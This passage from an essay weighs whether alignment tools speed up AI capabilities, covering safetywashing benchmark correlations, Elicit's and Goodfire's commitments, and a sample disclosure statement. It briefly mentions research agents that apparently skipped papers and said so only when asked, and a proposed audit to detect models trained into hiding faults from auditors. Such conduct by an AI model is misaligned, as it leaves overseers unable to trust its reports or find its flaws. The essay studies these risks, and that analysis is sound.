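Most of this work didn't need frontier models, which counts against the broad claim that safety research requires them. The need varied by field. All 43 theory contributions scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of the work on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. The most cited research also relied on stronger models more often, though citations are a rough measure of importance.

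The scoring is imprecise around the middle of the scale. The study's author scored ten papers by hand, matching the model exactly on five and differing by one step on the rest. The finding that few results depend on the frontier is more robust. Even when instructions encouraged the model to find such dependence, it put only 5% of a sample in the top category. But the study couldn't include unpublished research inside labs, where frontier-dependent work is most likely to be.

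The study's main limitation for toolmakers is that it measures how much safety work depends on capabilities, not how much safety tools advance them. A paper about a small, old model would score 2 even if it gave labs a better way to train large ones, while an evaluation that only a frontier model could take would score 4 even if labs learned nothing about training from it. Still, the study suggests that much alignment research needs something other than a stronger model, such as better theory or more time, and a tool that provides those has a better chance of helping alignment more than capabilities.

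### When a safety score is a capability score

A tool can also favour capabilities because its makers aimed it at the wrong target. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a test for this, building on the idea of capabilities externalities that Hendrycks, one of their number, had set out with Mazeika two years earlier. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and arranged them in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After putting the columns on a common scale, they found the direction along which the models differed most, called the first principal component or PC<sub>1</sub>. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's general capability score is then

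capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>

The last step uses a Spearman correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
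|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A lab could improve those scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. This can also happen unintentionally, for example if an alignment agent told to raise a model's TruthfulQA score does so by making the model more knowledgeable. If the agent had to reduce sycophancy instead, increasing general capability would probably not help.

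But a correlation across models doesn't show how a particular method affects one model. The Brier score, which reflects both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across chat models. Ren and colleagues note that the score may still isolate calibration when someone compares techniques on a single model. A high correlation is therefore a reason to measure capability alongside the safety goal, but not proof that a method improves both.

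Later tests support the general warning but complicate the details. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests was an exception. A question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or just poor reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their reasoning scores than to their scores on other bias tests.

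*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can depend on how the safety score is calculated. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The paper also found that an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models disappeared when 18 were tested. The makers of an alignment tool should therefore measure its effect on capability directly rather than rely on a published correlation for a benchmark with a similar name.

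### Ranking three tools

These arguments make it possible to compare tool A, which compares AI policies, and tool B, the literature assistant for alignment researchers, with a general coding agent that writes, runs and repairs any kind of software. The comparison needs two quantities for each group of users. Let *q* be the share of their working time that the tool affects, and *r* the number of times faster it makes that part. Their work as a whole then goes

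1 / (1 − *q* + *q*/*r*)

times as fast. Suppose the coding agent makes checkable programming three times as fast. If such programming takes up 60% of a capability researcher's time, 50% of the time of an alignment researcher who runs experiments, and 10% of a theorist's, it speeds up their work by 67%, 50% and 7%. These shares are invented, but the order is plausible. Even if half of all alignment researchers were experimenters, the agent would help capability research more.

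Suppose reading takes up 20% of researchers' time in both fields and tool B halves it. Both fields speed up by 11%. If the makers of B restrict it to alignment papers, and these are a quarter of what capability researchers read, capability research speeds up by only 2.6%. On Christiano's guesses, a tool that both fields use has to speed up safety research at least three times as much as capability research to do net good. The restricted version meets that threshold, while the general one falls far short. If alignment papers were half of what capability researchers read, even the restricted version would fall short.

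| Tool | Likely spillover into capability research | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A: policy comparison | Very low | Capability researchers spend almost no time comparing rules |
| B: literature assistant | Low to moderate | It depends on how much of what it covers is useful to both fields |
| General coding agent | High | It speeds up the checkable engineering on which capability research relies |

The ranking compares kinds of tool, but a team deciding what to build also has to consider which tools already exist. Capability researchers have excellent coding agents, so another one that is no better would hardly speed them up. An alignment team that only uses an existing coding agent gives capability researchers nothing new. A first-rate assistant for open-ended research, which the table leaves out, could speed them up more than another coding agent, because nobody has one yet.

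The tools' places can change. If the makers of B taught it to design experiments, run them and decide which results to pursue, it would do the coding agent's work and supply some of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. Restricting its library to alignment papers would then do little to limit the spillover.

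## How an organisation can support the claim that it is not accelerating capabilities

An organisation can choose a narrow subject for its tool, or limit a literature assistant to alignment papers. Funders and critics can't see most of these choices, so they must rely on what the organisation tells them. The table compares seven common claims with the four ways a tool can speed up AI progress without changing a model: money, feedback, research use and clearance.

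| Claim | What it closes | What an outsider could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not train models" | None of the four routes: it only rules out changed weights | Invoices for fine-tuning services; any models the organisation has released | All four routes |
| "Labs do not train on our data" | The part of feedback that runs through prompts and answers | The signed terms, the account settings and any data-sharing scheme the organisation has joined | Labs can read its papers, copy its code and try its product |
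| "Our spending is negligible" | Nothing completely, but it limits the money route | The yearly bill from each supplier; the bills of customers who rent models because of the tool | The other three routes |
| "We do not publish general techniques" | Much of feedback and research use | A written definition of "general"; an outside reviewer's record of what the organisation held back | Labs can work out a technique from the product, hire the staff or buy the company |
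| "We restrict who may use the tool" | Part of research use | Admission rules, refusals and a random sample of sessions | Whatever users publish or pass on |
| "We do not sell to frontier labs" | Labs' direct use of the tool, for research or for clearance | A customer list that an auditor has seen; a rule that survives a sale of the company | Lab staff with personal accounts; published results that labs can read |
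| "The benefit exceeds the cost" | None: it accepts that some routes are open | The estimate, its assumptions, trials with real users, and the result that would change the plan | Whether the estimate is right |

Some of these claims are hard to support together. Outsiders can't judge how general a technique is if the organisation keeps it secret, and an organisation that promises its users privacy can't easily let a reviewer read their sessions. Turning away labs and capability researchers also reduces revenue, which the organisation may later want to recover.

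A claim about today's customers also doesn't commit an organisation to anything in the future. A start-up that has never had an offer from a lab can truthfully say that it doesn't sell to labs. To assure funders about next year, it needs a rule that binds its managers and any future owner. Its legal form won't provide one. Elicit and the interpretability company Goodfire are both public benefit corporations, which must consider interests beyond those of their shareholders, but according to Tufts University's Fletcher School, OpenAI's for-profit business is one too.

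A low percentage can also mislead, because it can represent many people if a tool is widely used. If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds none about capability research, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*. For 600 sessions, that limit is 0.5%. If use is spread evenly among users, 0.5% is two people for a tool with 400 users, but 1,000 people for a tool with 200,000.

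### Elicit's promises and its record

In 2022 Ought, which made the research assistant Elicit, promised to favour safety research and altruistic users, monitor how the tool was used, and adjust its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. It also pointed out that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product.

That last reassurance held for about a year. Ought (2023) announced that its board had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, which could raise money and grow, and that most of its staff had moved there. Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt were two of the three board members who made the decision, so the board knew about the worry over capabilities. The board wrote that it may be important to keep the use of machine learning to help people answer hard questions "as advanced as technologically feasible". That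 fits the hope that human judgement will keep pace with AI, but it is not a promise to hold back capabilities.

Elicit raised $9 million from investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. It said that more than 200,000 researchers used its tool each month, including some at OpenAI. Some of those at OpenAI may well have been safety researchers, but with so many users, Elicit was not restricting access in any strict sense.

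In an October 2023 statement on AI safety, Elicit named the same two benefits Ought had expected: better reasoning and AI systems whose steps people can check. Elicit did not estimate its own effect on capability research.

Since then Elicit has found most of its users elsewhere. In *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* (2025), its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wrote that most people used it for biomedical or pharmaceutical questions. Elicit's April 2026 investor update reported enterprise agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies, and *Radically Better Reasoning*, a later episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, put the number at seven companies. In the update, Elicit acknowledged that health economics, its main market, isn't the most central field for managing the transition to advanced AI, and said that much of the work consists of persuading authorities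 that a drug is worthwhile. In 2022 Ought wanted AI to help more with reasoning than with persuasion. Elicit suggests it could partly address this by helping regulators too.

This record shows little of the promised concentration on safety research. But selling to drug companies probably also limited Elicit's effect on AI capabilities, because a toxicologist reviewing cancer drugs isn't training models. Both sides of Ought's comparison therefore look smaller, for a company of this size, than they did in 2022. Elicit's case that it reduces AI risk now depends largely on its plan to reach governments and leading AI companies. That plan could also increase the spillover into capabilities, because an AI company might use Elicit to decide which training experiment to run next as well as whether a model is safe to release.

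None of these documents divides Elicit's use into safety research, capability research and everything else, or estimates how much it speeds up either field. Elicit may have such figures privately. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the harms have outweighed the benefits, which was Ought's condition for changing course. Elicit did change course, but it gave funding and growth as its reasons. It told investors in 2026 that "we can't start with problems that don't have good revenue potential".

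Stuhlmüller's comments on the podcast show how partial information can mislead. He said that he personally spends about $2,000 a week on models, or roughly $100,000 a year. On the earlier estimate, that would bring AI progress forward by about 45 seconds. But the figure leaves out his colleagues' spending and the models that answer customers' questions, so it can't support a claim about the company's spending. He also said that many people now use Elicit through its API. This probably makes monitoring harder, since Elicit receives requests from other people's software and may not learn what they are for.

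Elicit has also developed a technique that could be useful well beyond medicine. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents to analyse about 100 papers. When he asked how many they had analysed, some answered that they hadn't done all of them. Elicit's solution is a small programming language in which the model writes a plan. Ordinary software then carries out the same steps on every document, even if there are 10,000. Stuhlmüller thinks the model companies are moving towards similar methods, and mentioned a workflow feature from Anthropic. An outsider can't tell from the similarity between the two products whether Anthropic copied Elicit or found the solution independently, as anyone with the same problem might have.

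### Goodfire and the labs as customers

Goodfire develops interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a model. In 2026 a critic asked why the company wouldn't promise not to take leading AI companies as customers, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, answered in detail.

The question arose because Goodfire wants developers to use its tools while they train a model. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a model that trains on mathematics written in the voice of a pirate, and gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to detect what each piece of text would teach the model, so that developers can teach it the mathematics without the pirate speech. Controlling what a model learns changes its weights, so Goodfire can't defend itself as an application builder would. McGrath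 also expects "a dramatically better return to scale", so developers would get more out of the same computing power. That would increase capabilities and might also help alignment.

McGrath wrote that Goodfire is not trying to create superintelligence through self-improvement, and that its methods would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. The critic thought this commitment should rule out the leading labs, since they openly pursue self-improving AI.

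McGrath replied that the labs were highly unlikely to become major customers because they would be terrible ones. Any lab would want exclusive use, so the deal would have to be enormous. At that price, the lab would have a strong incentive to build the technique itself, which it could probably do. Goodfire would also struggle to fit its methods into a lab's training software without revealing them.

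But he wouldn't exclude the labs. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. It might also develop techniques that help alignment and add a small, limited amount of capability. And if it found an alignment method that met a high standard, the method would be worthless unless someone used it when it mattered. He admitted that he hadn't yet worked out how that would happen.

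The point about an alignment method is convincing, because a permanent ban on selling to labs would keep a good method away from the models that most need it. His confidence about monitoring is less convincing, because a lab with a better monitor may run more research agents than it would otherwise risk running. A promise that allows "small" gains in capability means little unless it defines "small".

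The critic's main objection was that a lab could buy Goodfire. An acquisition would avoid most of the obstacles McGrath had described, because the lab would own the technique and employ the people who understood it. The critic also thought that labs could apply such methods late in training without major changes to their software, and asked where investors expected the profits to come from if not from frontier models.

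In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's executives partly answered the question about profits. They said their deals start in the seven figures and their customers come from fields such as life sciences, finance and government. Some customers have their own models, and others want to adapt an openly available one. McGrath also said that nobody should use these training techniques on a frontier model yet. That statement supports his account of Goodfire's present intentions, but it wouldn't bind a company that bought Goodfire.

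In the same interview, McGrath said that Goodfire withholds some of its research, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing everything would leave it no way to pull back if the work proved dangerous. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can't tell which one applies to a particular result. Outsiders also need to hear from former employees. The critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath replied that its default paperwork no longer included them, declined to give details, and agreed that the matter was a barrier to trust.

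Goodfire has a written safety policy for Ember, a product that lets people adjust a model's internal features. The policy describes removing features linked to dangerous content, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and vetting researchers who want access to the removed features. These measures address misuse but don't cover which customers Goodfire accepts or how it decides whether a technique would speed up capability research.

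Goodfire could address much of the criticism with a narrower promise that keeps McGrath's best reason intact. It could exempt monitoring tools and agree not to sell a training method to a frontier lab until the method had passed two tests. In the first, auditors would look for faults in models trained with the method, and McGrath has already suggested something close to this. If the auditors did worse than usual, the training might have taught the models to hide their faults. The second test would measure how much the method adds to general capability, since a method could pass the first and still make models much stronger. Any company that acquired Goodfire would also have to keep the promise.

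### Why a flat denial is harder to defend

An organisation that says "we do not accelerate capabilities" is claiming to have no accelerating effect by any route, including routes it hasn't thought of. A single such effect makes the claim false, and any organisation that pays a lab probably has one, even if it speeds up capabilities by only a minute. The claim also depends on what would have happened if the organisation had never existed, which nobody can observe.

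Small doubts also add up. If an organisation is 90% sure that it has closed each of the four routes, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, sure that it has closed all of them.

Saying "we have closed these routes and estimate the rest as small" is safer because one part can be wrong without making the rest wrong. If the organisation estimates its effect at two minutes and the right figure is ten, it can correct the figure without changing what its contracts mean. Critics can also see which routes it has considered and point out any it missed.

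This wording can still mislead, because an organisation could close three routes that never mattered and describe a large effect through the fourth as small. "Small" might mean a minute to one reader and a month to another, so the organisation has to give a number and explain how it reached that number.

### A statement for tool A

Suppose that tool A, the invented program that compares AI policies, has 40 public bodies as customers and pays $200,000 a year for models. If its makers could document everything in it, they might publish a statement like this:

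1. We rent models. We do not train or fine-tune them, and we do not pay anyone else to do so.
2. Last year we paid $200,000 for model access. We estimate that this brought AI progress forward by one or two minutes, or about six on our least favourable assumptions. We have not counted models that our customers may have rented elsewhere after trying our tool.
3. Our suppliers' terms, attached with their dates, bar them from training on our requests. They can still learn from anything we publish.
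4. We publish our collection of legal clauses. Before we publish a method, an outside reviewer considers whether it would improve AI systems at other kinds of work. Last year she cleared five methods and held back one.
5. We sell only to public bodies. Our articles of association forbid sales to companies that train frontier models, and our investors have agreed that any buyer of the company must keep this rule.
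6. The reviewer read 600 randomly chosen sessions and found none about AI research and development, so the true share is probably below 0.5%.
7. Our tool might help a lab to release a model sooner, for example if clearer rules make approval faster. We know of no such case and have not estimated the effect.
8. We believe that the tool does more good than harm. This is our judgement, not a measurement. If next year's review finds more than 12 sessions about AI research and development in 600, we will admit no new customers until we know why.

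Unlike Ought's promise to adjust its plans, the last sentence specifies a result that would show outsiders when the makers had to act. The threshold of 12 is arbitrary, but the makers would have chosen it before seeing the next review.

The makers of tool B, the literature assistant for alignment researchers, could reuse the sentences about renting models, spending and suppliers' terms with their own figures, but most of the other sentences would not hold for their tool.

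The session review fails first because almost everyone who uses B is doing AI research, whereas a civil servant comparing definitions of a serious incident clearly isn't. If someone asks B how reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour, the reviewer can't tell from the question whether the answer will help to make a model honest or better at programming.

The rule about customers would exclude many of the people B is for, because many alignment researchers work at the frontier labs it shuts out. If the makers admitted only the labs' safety teams, they would have to rely on those teams not to share the answers with the rest of the lab.

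B's makers would also have trouble with the sentence about publishing. A better way to find contradictions between alignment papers would probably work on papers in any field, so an honest reviewer would hold back much of the makers' best work.

Tool A's makers can reasonably treat faster release as a remote possibility, but Tool B's makers can't, because they want their users to find methods that make models safer, and labs may release models sooner once they have such methods. Tool B's makers would have to say that they expect this to happen sometimes, and explain why they think the added safety justifies the earlier releases.

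Finally, because B's spillover could be large, its makers would need a timed trial with both alignment and capability researchers, not just a belief that the tool does more good than harm. Suppose B sped up alignment research by 9% and capability research by 3% in the trial. That would just meet the three-to-one threshold that follows from Christiano's guesses. But if each figure could be wrong by three percentage points, the true effect could be anywhere from 12% for alignment and zero for capabilities to 6% for both. If it were 6% for both, B would do three times as much harm as good on the same guesses.
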